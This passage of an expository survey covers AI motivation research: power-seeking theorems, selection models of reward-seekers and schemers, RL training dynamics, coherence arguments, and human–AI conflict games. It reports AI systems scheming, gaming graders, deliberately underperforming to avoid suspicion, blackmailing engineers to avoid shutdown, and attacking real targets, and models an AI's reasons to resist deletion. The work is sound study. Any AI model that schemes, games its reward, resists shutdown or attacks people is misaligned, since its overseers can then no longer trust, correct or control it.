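This is the formal result closest to the catastrophic claim that Thorstad disputes, though it still assumes we are ignorant of the agent's goals. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment will be hard. But he observes that precise probabilities matter less when the stakes are this high, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

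An agent's gain in power does not always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it.

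## Selection models of which motives training favours

Training favours some of an AI's possible goals over others, so researchers cannot identify its goal by counting the possibilities. They use selection models to work out which motives produce the behaviour that training strengthens, and so which motives a trained AI is likely to have.

These models grew out of a dispute about reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, and some researchers predict that a capable AI trained this way will come to want reward itself. Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, disagreed in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his view, reward shapes an AI's habits, but the AI need not want reward or even have a concept of it. Suppose an AI tends to grab any trash near the centre of its view. If trainers reward it for collecting trash, that habit grows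 stronger without the AI thinking about reward.

The two views lead to different predictions once the AI can raise its score another way, such as by tampering with the program that calculates it. An AI with only the trash habit would keep grabbing trash, while one that wanted a high score would tamper with the program.

### A causal graph of selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat both views as applications of one principle, that we should expect an AI to have motives that lead it to act in ways that strengthen those motives. They use "motivation" loosely, to describe what the AI does without implying anything about inner desires. An AI is motivated to seek X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X, and X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one.

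One example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that judges the work. In the causal graph, arrows run from the AI's actions to the tests and the reward model's score, and from both of these to reward. Reward determines which motives will have influence once the AI is deployed. More arrows run from that influence to whatever the AI could do with it, such as gaining power or making paperclips.

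In a selection model, the modeller tries out one goal after another and checks whether an AI pursuing it would increase that goal's influence on the AI's behaviour. In a causal influence diagram, by contrast, the modeller starts with a known goal and looks for incentives. Suppose a competent AI wanted to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It would earn high reward during training to gain influence after deployment, which would help it make paperclips. Training would therefore strengthen its desire for paperclips, although nobody rewarded it for making any.

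Whether training favours a motive sometimes depends on what the AI can do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. If it can edit the file, it gets the number without earning any real reward, so training does not strengthen the motive. If it cannot, its best option may be to pass more tests, which would raise both the number and the real reward, and so strengthen the motive.

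A flawed reward puts the motive that developers intend at a disadvantage. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, so correct code fails it. An AI that wants to write correct code passes nine tests, while an AI that wants reward passes all ten, so training strengthens the desire for reward more. Mallen and Shlegeris expect good rewards to become harder to design as companies train AI on more difficult tasks.

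### Motives that look the same in training

Several very different motives could earn the highest possible reward in this graph.

| Type of AI | What it ultimately wants | Why it earns high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward | Reward is its goal |
| Influence-seeker | Influence over what the AI does after deployment | High reward leads to influence |
| Schemer | Something influence would help it get, such as long-term power | High reward leads to influence |
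| Kludge | A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together, these produce high reward |

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that wants influence after deployment for its own sake, or wants something that closely causes that influence. The term covers both reward-seekers and influence-seekers. Developers could distinguish them with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while an influence-seeker declines in order to protect its influence.

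After deployment, a fitness-seeker would probably keep responding to whatever its developers select for, which makes it easier to control than a schemer, though it could still be dangerous. A schemer would try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A schemer's goal can differ between situations. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and to avoid causing harm in others, though it rarely schemed.

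Scheming can also reduce an AI's reward, for example if the AI does poor work on safety research, makes a deal with its developers or tries to copy itself to another computer. A schemer might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and developers could then retrain it or stop using it.

A kludge is harder to predict, since its behaviour depends on which motives it contains. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training would produce a large collection of very narrow motives. On a new kind of task, the AI may have no habit that fits but may still be able to work out what would earn reward. Training then strengthens the more general motive. But developers may use only a few types of reward, and one narrow motive for each might be enough.

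### Priors, testing and reflection

If all of these motives earn the same reward, reward cannot determine which one an AI ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add priors, which are everything besides reward that makes a motive more or less likely. They compare the calculation to Bayesian inference, which combines the initial probability of a hypothesis with new evidence. If one motive starts out 50 times as likely as its rival, and training multiplies the rival's relative odds by 10, the first motive is still five times as likely.

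Much of the prior comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. Many current models probably finish training without learning forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Developers can make the intended motive more likely by describing it clearly in text the model learns from.

The other priors favour different motives. A single general motive may be simpler to store in a neural network than many special cases, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Another argument from counting goals favours schemers, since a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. It faces Thorstad's objection that a large number of possible bad goals does not make any of them likely.

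Selection for speed favours the alternatives to scheming, because a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the need for reward. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a habit may need no reasoning at all. A schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

Developers also test a model before they release it, and often change its training if they dislike the results. This creates a second kind of selection that can conflict with the first. A strict reward-seeker that accepts the offer in an honest test earns reward but becomes less likely to be deployed. Such testing removes motives that are visible in the results, so it could leave motives that make an AI cautious when it suspects a test.

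The model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. Mallen has since acknowledged this and written that reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motives. He compares reflection to human culture, which explains much of what people want that natural selection does not. If AI systems come to remember more, share ideas with each other and control their own learning, their motives could keep changing long after developers have finished selecting them.

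### How quickly a behaviour spreads

The causal graph shows which motives training could strengthen, but not how fast. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to calculate this for GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. After each batch of attempts, a behaviour's weight changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where Δθ is the change in the logarithm of the weight, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. $\bar{A}$ is the behaviour's average advantage, meaning how far its scores are above the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

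Suppose a model makes ten attempts. In two of them it reasons about what the grader (whatever scores its work) will reward, and scores 10. In the other eight it doesn't, and scores 5. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the two attempts each have an advantage of +2 and the other eight each have −0.5. If the constant is 0.1, reasoning about the grader gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04, while not doing so loses 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. If their shares are proportional to their weights, reasoning about the grader rises from 20 per cent of attempts to about 21.3 per cent. Over many batches, such small gains can make this reasoning dominant.

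A behaviour that never occurs has a π of 0 and cannot spread, however well it would have scored. A rare behaviour spreads slowly. If the model reasons about the grader in only one attempt in a hundred, about 90 per cent of groups of ten will contain no example. All ten attempts in such a group score 5, so training has no difference in scores to learn from.

The model's state before reinforcement learning therefore matters a great deal. The Beam researchers found that a model's behaviour before this training helped predict its later behaviour, although how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically during training. They predicted these changes more accurately by combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage in reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar effect as "rich-get-richer". *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space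 matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should influence which motives a model tries out, since reward can only act on those.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested a simple case in which a model had to learn to switch its approach after failing. The model kept its earlier habit below a certain threshold, but above it, the model found the new action during training and applied it across different rules. Developers might push a model over the threshold by increasing the training budget or repeating problems. But the experiments covered only one kind of conflict, and the formula fitted to them could not predict results for new model sizes.

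### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit that works in one environment may be useless in another, but working out what the grader rewards could help in both. *Physics of RL* uses this difference to model when reward-seeking will emerge. It sorts attempts into two types, according to whether the AI reasoned about reward. The AI has a separate skill level for each type in each environment, and skill improves with practice.

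In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat local habits in two ways. It may score better from the start and stay ahead if those habits do not improve too quickly, or it may start level and improve faster. Training in several environments also allows transfer, where what the AI learns in one carries over to the others.

Suppose reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well. The model then has a critical number of environments, N*, above which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. The less likely the AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it takes. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship is close to a straight line, which means that

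$$N^* \approx c\,p_0^{-k}$$

where p₀ is the initial probability of reward-seeking, and c and k are positive constants. If k were one half, for example, making reward-seeking 100 times rarer at the start would raise the critical number only tenfold. Simulations with environments that differed from each other also produced more reward-seeking as variety increased, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

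One reader of the post objected that reasoning about reward takes effort, so an AI may do better to improve its local skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also helps in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Variety in environments might therefore strengthen the general skills that developers want. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help an AI that does think about it, an assumption the post describes as probably unrealistic.

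Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait here is something about a model that can become more or less common during training, and its rate is how common it is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a way to measure the training pressures that change these rates, and reports that experiments on several models and training set-ups verified it.

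The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose an AI divides one unit of practice equally among N environments. A local habit improves by 2 per unit of practice but helps only in its own environment. Reasoning about the grader improves by 1 per unit, and a tenth of each gain carries over to every other environment. The improvement in any one environment is then

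$$\text{local habit: } \frac{2}{N} \qquad \text{reasoning about the grader: } \frac{1+0.1(N-1)}{N}$$

With one environment, the local habit improves twice as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 11, they improve at the same rate. With 100, the local habit improves by 0.02 and reasoning about the grader by about 0.11. This result depends on the tenth that carries over. If nothing carried over, the local habit would improve faster however many environments there were.

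Developers often broaden training to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. If the prediction holds for large models, broadening training could also make reward-seeking more likely.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An AI that wants reward and one that wants to help its users will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught a model to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite, then observed whose preference it followed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

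They taught the model these preferences by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a model may recognise a prompt that states them as a test. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behaved, so that the model could not just imitate that behaviour.

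Naming two opposed parties solved a problem that had spoiled earlier trials. A model that cares about users might assume they want whatever the grader rewards, and so look like a reward-seeker. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, decided the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the two copies as

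$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Here r₁ is how often the model uses a style after learning that the grader prefers it and the other party opposes it, and r₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, which makes changes comparable whether a style was initially common or rare. A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader.

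To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of a run that trained the model's capabilities without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the researchers instead set users, leadership and European law against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

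In another experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
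|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The choice was often explicit in the late model's reasoning.

The 87 per cent figure is close to the rate before the model read any of the documents. The late checkpoint was therefore already breaking most of its promises, and it largely stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that its honesty depended on what it expected to earn reward. But the experiment does not show why the model cared about the grader. Højmark and colleagues count an AI as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer could produce the same result.

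Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also made it much more sensitive to the grader's preferences in general. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it does not refute the o3 result, because it was one person's project during a training course, on a different model with different training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and expect reward-seeking to increase with more reinforcement learning and with a model's awareness of its own situation.

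### Signs of reward-seeking outside these tests

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other recent models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers to match. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

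Models can also take account of graders without mentioning them. Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers altered the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

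Some evidence comes from a real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

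We would expect reward-seekers to be interested in scoring. Influence-seekers and schemers would also want to know how to score well, and a kludge might include a habit of looking for the grader. The finding therefore doesn't show what the agents ultimately wanted, though it makes the attack harder to explain as a simple attempt to copy answers.

Reward-seeking is also distinct from danger. A reader of *Physics of RL* imagined an AI whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might force the user to exercise under threat of death without thinking about reward. The post's author agreed that the post's model does not separate good outcomes from bad ones, and added that a reward-seeker might behave well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward.

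### Changing which motive gets the credit

Developers usually correct a bad motive by adding training tasks on which it leads to the wrong answer. With the CoinRun agent, for example, they can move the coin during training. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail with a reward-seeker, because it can also work out what the grader will reward on the new tasks. It then earns full reward, so training does not select against its motive. Penalties for detected cheating have the same limitation if all the AI learns from them is when a monitor is likely to catch it.

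Another approach, called inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the reward. Suppose a model learns to cheat on tests that its developers cannot fix. If the developers tell it during training that it may pass the tests by any means, cheating no longer conflicts with its instructions. Training might then strengthen the motive to follow instructions, and the model would stop cheating when asked not to.

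Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that researchers cannot yet predict whether this will work. The model might connect the reward with following instructions, as intended, or it might become more of a reward-seeker and learn to act that way only in certain settings.

Puria has a similar concern about proposals to remove models' knowledge of how developers grade them. A model that knows less about graders may be less likely to think about its score. But current models tend to follow automated graders literally and try harder to understand what a person intends, perhaps because they can tell the two situations apart. If they lost that ability, they might start taking people's requests just as literally.

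## Whether an advanced AI behaves as one agent with stable goals

Most of the models so far treat an AI as one agent with one utility function that stays fixed across decisions, and several power-seeking theorems also assume that it maximises that function perfectly. The usual argument for this is that inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to give things up for nothing. A highly capable agent should avoid such losses, so it should behave as if it maximised expected utility.

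### The money pump

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one they prefer. Starting with mushroom, they pay a cent for pineapple, another for onion, and a third to get mushroom back. They now have the slice they started with and three cents less, and the same trades can be repeated.

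No utility function fits these preferences, because mushroom would need a higher number than itself. The loss also doesn't depend on surprise, since Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) counts a situation as a money pump only if the agent knew in advance what decisions it would face.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to amounts, using the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. A liver transplant saves one life for $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine saves three for $100,000. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could switch, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Apart from options too large for the budget, an administrator whose choices can't be improved this way acts as if every life had the same price, even if they refuse to put a price on lives.

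Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation on complicated problems. But he argues that an AI far more capable than people will still look coherent to them, because they will not notice the mistakes it fails to catch.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that this conclusion says almost nothing about what an AI will do. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. For any policy, Shah defines

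$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score higher. The pizza customer scores 3 for making the three swaps and would score at most 2 by refusing one, so the customer maximises this utility function while losing money. A robot that only twitches on the floor also maximises a utility function if that function rewards its twitches.

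Shah disputes the inference that an AI system will have dangerous goals because it is intelligent. People may still choose to build AI systems that pursue goals, but that claim is about people's choices and needs separate evidence.

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an observer cannot make an agent coherent by inventing a utility function for it, because the agent may have preferences of its own. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the classes. If the program prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions, even though some utility function fits all three choices.

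Designers have a reason to fix a program with inconsistent goals, and a program without that fault would have an advantage over it. Grace therefore treats coherence as a pressure on AI systems, and guesses that it favours goal-directed behaviour, since an agent that works for an outcome on some days and against it on others gets less done. Reinforcement learning probably adds to the pressure where reward depends on results, because a system that goes in circles earns less. But Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and points out that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

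### Agents that leave some options unranked

The coherence argument also relies on the claim that mathematical theorems prove an agent risks needless losses unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, says this claim is false. Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found that none of them proves this result.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It does not mention losses. One axiom is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another theorem does concern losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

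Preferences can be incomplete. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which they neither rank the options nor treat them as equal.

A money pump can exploit this gap. Someone who has the egg and a dollar swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this rule, the owner keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. Agents that can foresee the offers, and whose strict preferences are transitive, can always follow this rule without acting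 against a preference.

One reader replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and no sequence of moves can return it to where it started with less money. If it would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but said it rules out only cyclic preferences. The theorem also assumes that the agent can price every move, which means its preferences have no gaps.

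*Why not subagents* replies instead that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. The owner who has swapped for the album now refuses the egg alone, just as someone who preferred the album would. After enough such commitments, the agent might be indistinguishable from one that maximises utility. How soon that happens depends on how the agent chooses when it has no preference.

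Gaps in an agent's preferences might also be useful to designers. Benavoli and colleagues cite another of Thornley's results, about an agent with a shutdown button. Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and an agent with that preference will try to cause or prevent the press. An agent with a gap there would have no reason to give anything up to influence the button.

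### Services and characters

Some researchers doubt that advanced AI should be modelled as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes it as a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some services could develop others. Each service might optimise something within its task, but the collection need not have a utility function of its own, just as the businesses in a town need not share one.

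Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives an economic reason to expect agents anyway. Systems that choose their own actions are more useful and can learn more, so developers who build them will do better. Developers now sell such agents. Drexler's picture still applies where customers limit an agent's task, time and permissions.

The simulator account, set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, holds that goals belong to the characters a language model imitates and not to the model itself. The model learns to imitate many characters because it is trained to predict the words of honest people, liars and fictional villains. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses a guessing game to show how a model differs from a person. A person who thinks of an object for others to guess keeps the same object in mind. A language model may never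 have a fixed object, so regenerating its final answer may give a different one that also fits its earlier replies.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) extends this account to later training. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This could explain why a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks sometimes behaves badly elsewhere, since the training also affects the Assistant's character. An AI like this could be fairly consistent while it stays in character. The account leaves open whether the underlying model also has goals of its own.

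### Do trained systems have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested language models for consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome. The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Given open-ended choices, these models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

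Models that answered at random would not produce this pattern. But a choice between two outcomes cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To tell them apart, researchers would have to add something like the extra dollar to one outcome and see whether it settles the choice. The values models appear to hold in surveys can also shift when only the format of the questions changes, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

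In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured agents' behaviour rather than their statements. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in turn, but no training maze contained more than one object. They then tested each agent 100 times on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects.

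For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores was the logarithm of the odds of choosing one object over the other. Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a black ring by 3 to 1, and the ring over a blue diamond by 2 to 1. If its choices fit the scores, it should choose the cross over the diamond by 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

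The agents' consistency is striking, even in a toy world, because nothing in training had rewarded them for ranking objects. Agents trained on one target and then another still valued features of the first. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the training order could significantly change what the agent ended up valuing.

### Random errors and consistent ones

An AI with the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task, usually at least 30 times, and splitting the average error into two parts:

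$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two models write code that has to pass two tests. One always passes the first test and always fails the second, while the other passes each test half the time. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's average result on each test is 0.5, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, and its error-incoherence is 50 per cent.

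Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain the effect.

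Size had mixed effects. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target faster than they learned to keep heading towards it.

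Comparisons between models need care because error-incoherence also reflects ability. If a task has one test and a model passes it 80 per cent of the time, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 80 per cent. For a model that passes 20 per cent of the time, it is 20 per cent. The comparison of short and long attempts largely avoids this problem because accuracy was similar in both groups.

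Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their measurements, because varied results can come from a single purpose, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. They also believe that the rewards for their tasks were well specified, and warn that where rewards are not, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The tests in which o3 increasingly sided with its grader give that warning some support.

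### When judgement and conduct diverge

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The accompanying technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists 19 instances across 122 attempts, with no known real-world harm. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Random error is a poor explanation for conduct with that many connected steps.

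UK AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. The model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, however, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

A researcher who inferred the model's utility function from those answers would have predicted its actions wrongly. The model may have different motives when it makes ethical judgements and when it works on a hacking task, as Baum's analysis of separate alignment and task training would suggest. Or it may have one set of motives that gives more weight to finishing the task than to avoiding the harm. The replays are compatible with both explanations. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their restraint may not carry over to situations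 they believe are real.

Anthropic has studied whether training can produce a character that holds across situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid shutdown. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test in which the model itself faced the dilemma.

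Anthropic found that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 84 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Those scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, they cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level.

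The persona account would predict this if the training changed the Assistant's character. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments show that a lesson can carry over from advice to action, but they do not justify assuming that it will.

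### Modelling an AI that is only partly consistent

If an AI is consistent within one kind of task, a modeller can give it a utility function for that task and test whether the function predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The off-switch calculation requires little more than this consistency, because it concerns one decision about one action. The condition for deterring contract violations also requires only an agent that responds to rewards and penalties in the task. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires only a retargetable procedure, even if it performs badly. Tarsney's result about absolute power is more vulnerable to inconsistency, because it assumes agents that maximise expected utility over the whole sequence of decisions.

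Long plans depend on stable goals more than short ones do. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps and fails if the AI drifts from its goal at any of them. If the AI keeps to its goal with probability 0.99 at each step, the plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. At 0.999, it succeeds about 90 per cent. A small gain in consistency can therefore make a long plan feasible, as can an ability to notice and correct drift.

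Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers is one way to correct errors, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. With a squared bias and a variance of 0.25 each, averaging five answers would cut the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to about 17 per cent. An AI acting in the world often cannot average several attempts, because it cannot undo the first.

Inconsistency offers much less protection when a single bad run can do the harm. If an AI attacks in 5 per cent of its runs, the chance of at least one attack in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If a plan needed ten copies to attack at once and each decided independently, the chance of all ten attacking would be about one in 10 trillion. But copies of a model share their training and may be able to exchange messages, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. A modeller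 who assumes a range of possible goals instead of one fixed goal therefore also has to estimate how often the copies will pursue the same one.

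## Conflict games between humans and AI systems

Researchers who model conflict between humans and AI usually assume that copies of an AI pursue the same goal. They treat all AI systems as one player and all of humanity as another. The AI player has aims that partly conflict with human ones, unlike the assistant in the off-switch game. It also might win a fight, which distinguishes it from the agent in the contract models.

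### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company would rather own an AI that shares 80 per cent of the company's goals than one that shares 40 per cent, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the second. That AI then has a reason to resist. The courts and the police would side with the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable anyone who might intervene.

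In this model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. Each cell of the payoff matrix lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both sides get 1,000 if they both attack but would get 3,000 if they both stayed peaceful.

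The order of the payoffs depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of what exists, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce an assurance game or a game of chicken. They also limit the model to moderately powerful AI, which people cannot reliably control but which could lose a war.

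Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose that under this right, if the AI obeys while humans exploit it, the AI is guaranteed 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it.

But this peace is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since everything it gains from the right is a loss to humans.

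### Peace through repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power.

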